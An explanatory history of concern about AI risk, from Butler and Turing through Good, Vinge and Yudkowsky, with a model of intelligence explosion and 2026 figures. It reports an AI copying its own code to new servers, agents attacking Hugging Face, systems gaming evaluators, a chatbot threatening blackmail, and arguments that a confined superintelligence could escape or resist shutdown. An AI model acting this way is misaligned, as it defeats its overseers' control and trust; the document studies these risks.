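# How concern about AI risk grew, from early speculation about superintelligence to drones, jobs and infrastructure

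## The main worries about AI and the people who raised them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building machines that do things people need intelligence for, such as translating a text, driving a car or proving a theorem. The term also refers to the machines themselves. People worried about such machines before they existed. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". In a September 2026 poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

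Between those dates people had two rather different worries. One was that a machine might outthink everybody, and that nobody could then stop it. The other was what machines already in use might do. A drone might pick its own targets, for example, or a program might take over a junior clerk's job.

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce its mistakes. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, dates the turning point to 2012, when better hardware let researchers build much larger neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units with adjustable connections. After that, capable machines seemed less remote, and people who had argued about imaginary systems could run experiments on real ones.

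### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. A system that was better than any living person at physics, military command and sales would be a candidate, but a chess program would not, however well it plays, because it excels at only one game. Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would build a superintelligence.

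One proposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and each generation would speed up the next. A modest example would be an AI that wrote a better training program, which produced an AI able to write an even better one.

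"Singularity" is a looser term than "intelligence explosion". It refers to a supposed point after which technical change is too fast for people to foresee or direct. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, although an intelligence explosion is a mechanism and "singularity" describes how events would look to the people living through them.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In minor cases, this is close to ordinary quality control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites an early chatbot that told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The chatbot was misaligned in this sense because nobody had intended that output.

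A much worse problem is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, for example because copies of it are running on computers that its owners cannot reach. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own code to new servers. But loss of control would require more than copying files in a laboratory, and they judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the necessary abilities.

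An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The definition includes some outcomes that most people would survive, such as a worldwide dictatorship that AI surveillance made impossible to overthrow.

The terms for systems already in use are plainer. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that finds and strikes a vehicle without anyone approving the strike. Smart infrastructure means power, transport, markets or city services that run partly on networked sensors and automated decisions, such as traffic lights that change their timing when road sensors detect a queue.

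Hype, meaning a claim stronger than its evidence, can exaggerate either the harms or the benefits of AI. Bengio and colleagues classify about 60% of jobs in advanced economies as "exposed" to general-purpose AI, meaning that AI can automate or help with tasks in those jobs. That figure alone doesn't show that AI will destroy those jobs or double their output, so either claim would be hype.

### How people can check a worry

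A speculative concern is a worry about systems that did not exist when someone raised it, and it rests mainly on argument. A proximal concern is about systems already in use or close to it. Someone who doubts a claim about self-driving cars can count crashes per mile, but there is no superintelligence to observe when testing the claim that one would resist shutdown. Someone who doubts that claim has to look for a false premise in the argument, or test a premise on today's weaker systems and then ask whether the result carries over.

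Bengio and colleagues find that the research they review is uneven in the same way. Researchers now have robust data on harms from AI-generated media and on weaknesses in software security. But for risks that depend on future abilities, they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

Calling a worry "speculative" means that its effects are uncertain, not that it is silly or far off. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) separated the more common labels "near-term" and "long-term" into four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. People switch between these scales without noticing. For example, someone might worry that algorithms now in use will entrench inequality for generations. We can inspect those algorithms today, but their lasting effect is still a conjecture.

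A concern that begins as speculation can also gain evidence. For decades, programs that attacked outsiders against their makers' wishes existed mainly in stories and thought experiments. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. The incident falls short of loss of control as defined above, because OpenAI could still act against the agents, but it gave believers and doubters a real case to examine.

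Waiting for such cases risks acting too late. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* connects this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and often too late to change once they are clear. As a compromise, the article suggests studying effects 5 to 15 years ahead, which are close enough to tie to current trends and far enough away to alter. That would help with some worries, but it would do little for the worry about a sudden event that leaves no time for correction.

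### A badly worded instruction, large and small

The two kinds of concern can share a mechanism, such as a machine carrying out a badly worded instruction. A person wants something that is hard to describe or measure, so they give the machine a substitute goal that is easier to score. The machine then searches for whatever scores best. Nobody notices a problem while the substitute matches what the person wants, but when the two differ, the machine follows the substitute.

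In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a machine that plays war games. If its rules for victory do not match what a country wants, it may find a policy that wins by those rules but destroys the country.

Bostrom's later example is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory, and it has a reason to resist its overseers, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Burden considers whether better wording would solve the problem, using the task of making one million paperclips and then shutting down safely. The machine can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps recounting and converts more of the planet into counting equipment, because this always makes it a little more certain.

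Nobody can test the paperclip machine, but researchers already see AI systems that meet the goal used in training without doing what their designers wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wanted correct answers but gave AI systems feedback that rewarded human evaluators' approval. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

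This is decent evidence that the gap appears in ordinary practice, without superintelligence, but weak evidence for Bostrom's claim that the machine would overpower the people who try to correct it. Doing that would require abilities the systems in the experiment did not have.

Such failures can happen even when the goal is well worded. In another experiment in the same review, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because training had never given it a reason to distinguish the coin from its location.

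Shared mechanisms like these are one reason to doubt that the worries should be treated separately. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh describe two seemingly separate communities of researchers, one focused on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, the other on AI with broad superhuman abilities. They argue that it is a mistake to see the issues as disconnected.

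### Who did the worrying

The first group were early computer scientists and mathematicians, including Wiener, Good and Alan Turing, who wrote about the consequences of thinking machines alongside their technical work. From about 2000, much of the argument came from people without a research post or formal training in the field, who worked largely online. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky. Philosophers joined them, above all Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

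AI researchers in universities and companies took up the question in larger numbers after 2014. Two of the most prominent are Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international review, and Stuart Russell of the University of California at Berkeley. Social scientists mostly started with jobs, privacy and discrimination. Campaigners have pressed both kinds of concern. The group Irreplaceable, for instance, launched a campaign in late 2026 to halt all development of the most advanced AI, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement.

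Company leaders are unusual among the people raising concerns because they are building the technology they warn about. AP reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Russell called the industry "comparable to playing Russian roulette". These leaders see unreleased systems that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously. But they also stand to gain if people believe their products are immensely powerful, so the warnings are hard to judge.

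What prompts a warning also matters. In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that superintelligence was arriving soon and that people might lose control of it. He was responding to an Anthropic employee's claim that the company's model Claude had solved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but nobody had yet checked the proof.

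Journalists have been reporting these concerns to the public, often in starker terms, since well before the current AI boom. Wiener first presented his 1960 paper as a speech in late 1959, under the same sober title. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping about him headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil".

### Dates, and why they do not form a relay

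| Year | Turning point |
|---|---|
| 1863 | Samuel Butler predicts the supremacy of machines in "Darwin among the Machines". |
| 1949 | Norbert Wiener drafts a newspaper essay on smart machines and human labour. |
| 1951 | Alan Turing writes that people should expect intelligent machines to take control. |
| 1960 | Wiener warns in the journal *Science* about machines with the wrong rules for victory. |
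| 1965 | I. J. Good describes the intelligence explosion. |
| 1993 | An essay by Vernor Vinge brings the word "singularity" into wider use. |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. |
| 2012 | Larger neural networks start the deep learning boom. |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | An open letter calls for research on making AI robust and beneficial. |
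| 2022 | OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT. |
| 2023 | Hundreds of experts and public figures sign a statement on extinction risk, and governments hold a safety summit at Bletchley Park. |
| 2026 | AI agents under test at OpenAI attack Hugging Face. |

In the table, the worry about superintelligence passes roughly from scientists to amateurs to philosophers, and eventually to governments, where it turns practical. The worry about jobs doesn't follow this order. It is as old as the computer-age worry about control, and Wiener had both. *The New York Times* invited him to write an essay in 1949, two years before Turing's remark about machines taking control. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) asked what smart machines would do to society and human labour, eleven years before he published his war-game example. The essay then lay in an archive at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until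 a scholar came across it in December 2012.

Both worries have persisted. Bengio and colleagues assess labour markets and loss of control in the same chapter. In December 2026, AP reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. In a framework from March of that year, the White House asked Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs from surging.

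## What early scientists thought would happen if AI succeeded

Most early work on machine intelligence was about whether it was possible. A few writers supposed that it was and asked what would follow. Nearly all of them concluded that people would end up with less power than the machines, but they started from different premises. Butler argued from evolution, Turing from learning, Wiener from speed and badly chosen goals, and Good from machines that design machines. An objection that defeats one of these arguments therefore may not defeat the others.

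### Butler's evolving machines

The oldest of the arguments is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. Samuel Butler wrote it at 27, soon after reading Darwin's *The Origin of Species*, and signed it "Cellarius".

He first argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* in a fraction of the time that plants and animals need to change. He then compared usefulness to people with natural selection. People keep making the machines that serve them well, and the others die out, as he thought large clocks might once everybody used a watch. Finally, he said that inventors kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans.

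Butler's machines take over without rebelling. They still need people to feed them, mend them and build their successors, so they treat people roughly as people treat horses and dogs. He thought people would probably be better off that way. Meanwhile, more and more workers spend their lives tending machines. Butler ended by demanding that people destroy every machine, and added that if they could not, they were already enslaved.

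The letter is partly a joke, and its evolutionary premise has an obvious weakness, because people decide which machines to copy and so selection ought to favour obedient ones. The best defence of Butler is that people who buy machines one at a time, each for a good reason, come to depend on them without choosing to, whether or not any machine ever thinks.

Butler kept changing his mind about machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) describes two of his later works. In a second letter, in 1865, he presented machines as extensions of the human body that improve the species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines live on people like parasites, and the worry is that they would make physical differences between people matter so little that human bodies would degenerate.

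Novelists and magazine writers took the idea further than scientists did. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which brought the word "robot" into English, factory robots revolt and then fight over the formula for making more of themselves. Taylor and Dorin also describe John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), in which a people on a distant planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. This is the core idea of the intelligence explosion, which Good described in a scientific publication thirty years later.

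### Turing on the radio

Turing had a theory of how a machine might think, which Butler had lacked. He presented it to the public in 1951, in two BBC radio talks. He gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on *The '51 Society*, where a guest spoke each week and a panel replied. The other talk, *Can digital computers think?*, aired on the highbrow Third Programme on 15 May.

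No recording of Turing's Third Programme talk survives, but Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, sets out its argument from the BBC's transcript. He argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other calculating machine. If a brain is also a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing granted that the computers of 1951 did not do this. He didn't know how to write the program, though he expected the process to be close to teaching.

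The second premise is the disputed one, and Turing's fellow speakers resisted his conclusion. They were worried about newspapers that called computers "electronic brains". The physicist Douglas Hartree told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly", and cited the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. The mathematician Max Newman was less sure, because programmers could already write short programs whose course they could not predict. Turing rejected the usual reading of Lovelace. He agreed that a computer does only what people order, but said they may not know what their orders will lead to. Every later argument about loss of control depends on that possibility.

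In the lecture for *The '51 Society*, Turing expected machines to outstrip people soon after they could think by his method. They would not die, he argued, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He therefore thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*. He moved from greater intelligence to control in a single sentence, without explaining why the machines would want control or how they would get it.

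A year earlier, Turing had been more careful about runaway growth. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, notes that Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, in his 1950 paper. A neutron entering a pile below a critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but above that size the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought something similar happened in some human minds, where one idea sets off many more. He asked whether it could also happen in machines and left the question open.

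How seriously Turing meant the warnings is disputed. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) argues that he was making fun of the alarmists. The press of the late 1940s had predicted that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control". Turing said that even if people could save themselves by switching off the power at the right moments, they would "feel greatly humbled", and that the pig or the rat might also supersede them. The article also reads his mention of the satire *Erewhon* as a sign of irony.

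The tone is playful, but the next lines of the broadcast suggest that Turing was not only mocking. He added that people no longer worry about pigs and rats because those animals have shown so little progress, and that the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and something that could reasonably cause anxiety. Gonçalves describes Turing as treating his critics "half-seriously", which fits this passage better than pure mockery does.

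In 1952 Turing guessed that a computer would need at least a hundred years to pass his test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in a typed conversation. In 2018 Oxford University Press saw no reason to doubt him and concluded that the time for planning was far off, if it would ever come. In 2024 Gonçalves argued that language models had passed the test in the way that mattered to Turing, because they acquire their abilities by learning instead of working through prepared answers. Conversing like a person is far from taking control of anything, but the hundred-year estimate is no longer a reason to delay planning.

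### Wiener's two clocks

The argument in Wiener's 1960 paper requires a machine that learns, works faster than its operators and pursues a goal they have specified badly. It does not depend on machines becoming more intelligent than people. Wiener thought there would be some level at which the brain was better, at least for a long time.

Wiener had a working example, an IBM program that played checkers. It gave numerical weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to match those that had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines already escaped their makers' complete control, though only in checkers.

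Speed makes this dangerous. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything a machine did, but the explanation could come long after the machine had finished. A driver who understands the car perfectly will still hit the wall if the information reaches him too late. Wiener also described a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. Even with an off switch, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

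His remedy was to get the goal right before starting the machine. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, they had better be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He compared such machines to the magic in old tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

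Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both very capable and perfectly obedient. A slaveholder wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and always submits, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". This is the weakest part of the paper, because human slaves had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and he gives no reason why a machine should have any beyond the goal its makers supply.

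Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, made much the same point in *Science* a few months later. He argued that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. This is a good answer to the comparison with slavery but a poor one to the bottle factory example, where the machine causes trouble by carrying out the programmer's stated intention.

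### Good's last invention

I. J. Good had worked under Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

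Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how anyone would meet this condition. It is close to circular, because people would learn to control the machine by asking it, and that works only if it already answers honestly and in their interest. A machine with other aims could offer a method that fails.

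Good was nevertheless hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century. No one did, and he later turned against the claim about survival. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the journalist James Barrat quotes autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, suspected that "survival" should have been "extinction".

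Good also made two assumptions that do not follow from his definition. He assumed that there is enough room above human ability for many further steps, and that the steps do not become so hard that even the improved designer slows down.

### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1993 he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

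Vinge accepted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but didn't expect the machine to be docile. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He considered confining it and letting it only answer questions, but argued that it could still escape. If it thought a million times faster than its jailers, it would have what felt like years to devise advice that seemed helpful but would also set it free. This argument assumes that the machine would want to escape, which Vinge doesn't show, and that the jailers would act on advice they didn't understand, which is more plausible.

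He also argued that nobody would stop, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought superhuman intelligence might also arise if computer networks became intelligent together with their users, if people merged their thinking with computers, or if biologists improved the brain itself. He preferred routes that kept humans involved, though he did not think they were safe.

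Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the worry to a general audience in April 2000 with *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He had started thinking about it after a conversation with Ray Kurzweil, who was far more optimistic about the same trends. Joy expected computers by 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought might be enough for intelligent robots.

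But most of Joy's argument does not depend on superintelligence. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the molecular scale, because he expected all three to produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a self-copying organism or device can spread. Joy also feared that these technologies would require mainly knowledge, not the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons need, so a small group or one person could do enormous damage. He asked scientists to give up certain lines of research, a proposal he called relinquishment.

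Vinge's point about competition is an objection to relinquishment. If knowledge is all that anyone needs to build a dangerous technology, everyone has to hold back, and checking that they do is harder than counting missiles. Joy knew this and hoped for verification modeled on arms treaties, along with a code of conduct for scientists. Oxford University Press uses his line that "we are on the cusp of the further perfection of extreme evil" as an example of the style that Turing mocked. The line is overwrought, but that is not a reason to reject what Joy said about self-copying.

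### A question at the back of the textbook

AI researchers gave the matter some attention. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995, became the field's standard textbook. Its last chapter has a short section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which borrows a scene from David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the scene, a young man confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking what would follow if they were right. Russell and Norvig remarked that AI researchers could be just as confused when asked what happens if they succeed.

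Later editions of the book gave the subject more space. The second edition, in 2003, added a discussion of ethics and risks that listed six dangers, from lost jobs to the end of the human race. The third, in 2010, discussed Good's intelligence explosion and the design of friendly AI, and in its closing pages Russell and Norvig warned of a threat to "human autonomy, freedom, and even survival". In the fourth, in 2020, they raised the concern in the first chapter. Until then the book had mostly described AI as building machines that achieve the objectives people give them. Russell and Norvig now called this the "standard model" and said it was inadequate because people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, a point Wiener had made sixty years earlier.

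The question stayed marginal for so long largely because the machines barely worked, so researchers had little use for a plan to control one that was smarter than everybody. Programs that did well on a small, tidy problem often failed when the problem grew or the surroundings changed. Researchers used the term "AI winters" for the times when funders withdrew and interest collapsed after periods of large promises. In *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for computing, the database researcher Jim Gray wrote that the field was still in such a winter. He expected a machine to pass Turing's test within 50 years, but not in the next decade, and thought that researchers were "missing something *very* fundamental".

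Researchers also had a professional reason not to voice concern. Hartree's generation had spent years telling the public that computers were not brains, and later researchers had to live down their colleagues' failed forecasts. Anyone who worried publicly about what would happen if AI succeeded seemed to be claiming that it soon would. As late as 2009, most members of a panel of AI researchers were sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

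This was a sensible way to set priorities, but it did not answer Good and Vinge's argument, which was about what would happen if a machine reached a certain level. Researchers could infer from the weak machines of 1995 that this was unlikely to happen soon, as the failure of Good's own forecast confirms, but they could infer very little about what would follow once it did.

### Does an explosion follow?

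Good's conditional can be examined with a little mathematics. Let I be the ability of the best AI at AI research, starting at 1. An illustrative model, which is not Good's own, is

dI/dt = c·I^k

The left side is how fast ability rises. The constant c, here 0.1 a year, sets the starting speed. The exponent k is the returns to research, or how much a more able researcher speeds up further improvement. When ability doubles, improvement is about 1.4 times as fast if k is 0.5, twice as fast if k is 1, and four times as fast if k is 2.

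After t years, ability is (1 + 0.05t)² for k = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for k = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for k = 2. The table gives the values.

| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | diverges |

In every column, a better machine designs better machines and each improvement helps with the next, as Good said. The last column is the only one where ability grows without limit as the ten-year mark approaches, because its formula divides by zero at that point. In reality, a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments would slow the process long before then, and the equation would no longer describe it.

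So Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His conclusion depends on the returns to research, which he assumed. Even when k is above 1, growth need not be sudden. With k = 1.1, ability also diverges, but only after a hundred years, and at ten years it is just 2.87. But low returns do not keep machines below human level. With k = 0.5, ability still rises forever, and people might eventually fall behind, though they would have decades to notice and respond. The value of k therefore matters most to the fear that there would be no time to correct a mistake.

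In the early rows, the three cases are too close to tell apart by observation. After one year they differ by less than one percent, and real measurements of AI ability are much less precise than that. In the fast case, little time remains once the difference is obvious.

A common objection is that k must be low because intelligence is complicated. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made it in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They described a "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next advance, so progress slows. Vinge himself had seen this possibility. He wrote that one sign that no singularity was coming would be that computer hardware stopped improving because people could not automate the increasingly difficult work of designing it.

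There is good evidence that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies hired more and more researchers.

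But AI might avoid this slowdown. A company needs decades to train and hire 18 times as many engineers, but it could copy a program that does an engineer's work as soon as it had the computers to run it. This would help only where researchers are scarce. If 18 times as many researchers shared the same computers, they might spend much of their day waiting for experiments to finish. The complexity objection is therefore a reason to expect lower returns, but it does not show that they are too low for an intelligence explosion.

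### Measurements from 2026

For decades nobody could measure this, because no AI did enough AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

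These two findings are compatible. If AI took over 26% of the work and finished it instantly, and the rest took as long as before, a project would need 74% of its former time, making the company about 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace. The real gain could be smaller, since Claude's share isn't instantaneous and people have to check it, or larger, if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

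The 26% is the less certain of the two figures. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, and it benefits commercially if customers believe its product can do research. The finding about pace runs against that interest, so it is somewhat more credible, although it is also a company's account of itself.

Neither number is an estimate of k. A company whose research becomes 1.35 times as fast and stays there has made a single gain, as it might by buying better computers. Good's explosion would require the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. To test for that, someone would have to measure the pace of research at several successive levels of AI ability. They would also need to record the number of staff and the amount of computing power at each level, because companies that adopt better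 AI also tend to hire people and buy chips.

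## How amateurs and philosophers built the argument outside AI research

In 1970 I. J. Good proposed an association to discuss machine superintelligence, and hoped that people would have studied the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. AI researchers did not found such an association. About twenty years later, enthusiasts for future technology took up the subject on internet mailing lists, and many were looking forward to superintelligence.

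### Mailing lists and an institute

The Extropians list began in the early 1990s as a meeting place for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They argued about nanotechnology, life extension and copying brains into computers. Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky all took part. Nobody needed a degree to post, and a long argument might get a detailed reply the same day.

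Yudkowsky was a teenager when he joined. He never attended college. A journalist who had interviewed him wrote in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his work had "the arrogance of the autodidact", but considered this part of his charm. In February 2000 a second list, SL4, opened for people who found the Extropians too tame. The name stood for "shock level four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had invented to rate how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly.

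That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. The institute later became known for warning about superintelligence, but it began as an attempt to build one. Its tax filings, quoted in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It also started work on a programming language, Flare, for building that AI.

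### Why Yudkowsky was in a hurry

In 1997 Yudkowsky had believed that a superintelligence would do what was right without anyone having to arrange it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed his reasoning, which went roughly like this. Let p be the probability that life has a meaning, and suppose that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of an action A is then

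EV(A) = p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

where V(A) is what A is worth if life does have a meaning. The second term vanishes, so people can act as if life has a meaning even when they doubt it. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so someone should build a superintelligence to find it. Yudkowsky also thought there was little time, because weapons based on nanotechnology might destroy humanity first.

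The algebra is correct, but the value of zero is wrong because someone who thinks life has no ultimate meaning may still prefer not to be killed, and so would not value the outcomes equally. Yudkowsky later found another mistake. He had assumed that some argument could persuade any possible mind, and that this was what people meant by "right".

Yudkowsky began to notice the problem in 2000, while thinking about Atkins, who was funding the institute. Atkins would presumably prefer to stay alive even if life were meaningless, and Yudkowsky did not want to deceive him about what his money might do. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls starting to design a fallback morality for the AI to fix what seemed a minor flaw.

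He told these stories years later to teach readers a lesson about reasoning, and he warned that he did not trust his memory of the details. But a long text from 2001 survives, and in it he is about halfway between his old view and his later one.

### Friendly AI in 2001

On 18 April 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that a draft was ready for comment, in a message headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He asked them to check its list of frequently asked questions first, since he had already heard quite a few objections. The finished version came out in June and was well over 200 pages long.

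In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to design an AI that would benefit people however intelligent it became. He ruled out methods that relied on keeping the AI stupid, deceiving it or holding it by force, because he expected them all to fail in the long run.

Yudkowsky considered an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis and turns the whole solar system into computing equipment, killing everybody in the process. He saw two ways this could happen. An AI that wanted to help people might treat the proof as one step towards helping them and overlook the side effects. He wasn't very worried about that, because an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice that killing people does not help them, and because programmers would see many smaller mistakes of the same sort in the laboratory first. Alternatively, programmers might make the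 proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which he thought would take "sheer gibbering stupidity".

His policy chapter opposed both regulation and Bill Joy's relinquishment. He argued that AI should come first because a safe AI would do more to protect people from nanotechnology than safe nanotechnology would do to protect them from AI. He also expected faster computers to let less and less able teams build an AI, without reducing the skill needed to make it Friendly. This is a much better argument than the one from 1997, but it supports starting safety work early, and it supports building the AI early only if the safety work is finished.

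### The change of mind

In late 2002 Yudkowsky asked what his designs from 1997 would have done if anyone had built them, and concluded that they would have killed everyone. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, describes this as the moment he understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Until then he had compared his project with its rivals, as if the best one would be good enough. He now thought that success required meeting a fixed standard, and that every project might fall short of it.

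He therefore stopped planning to write code, which lowered his standing among people who wanted to build human-level AI and respected programmers more than theorists. He had also come to believe that only a tiny fraction of possible designs would turn out well, and that a builder who did not know how to find them was very unlikely to hit on one by luck.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. Programmers would not give it a list of moral rules. The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) later gave a good reason for avoiding fixed rules, which was that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting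 to bring back slavery.

But nobody knows how to carry out the proposal, which would require calculating what billions of people would want after they had all changed. Different ways of extrapolating might well give different answers. People could not easily check the result either, since by assumption it reflects what wiser versions of themselves would want.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was presenting AI mainly as a danger. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared in an academic book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that people imagine an AI as a sort of person who might feel grateful or resentful, but that most possible minds would be nothing like that. He wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

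He also retold a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well in their tests but failed in use. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on cloudy days and the pictures without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is probably a legend, since nobody has traced the original experiment. Researchers have since produced the same kind of failure, for example in the agent that kept running to where a coin used to be.

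### The argument that resulted

Bostrom later named the argument's starting point the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Intelligence" here means skill at finding ways to reach goals. A chess program that becomes stronger gets better at winning, but its goal stays the same.

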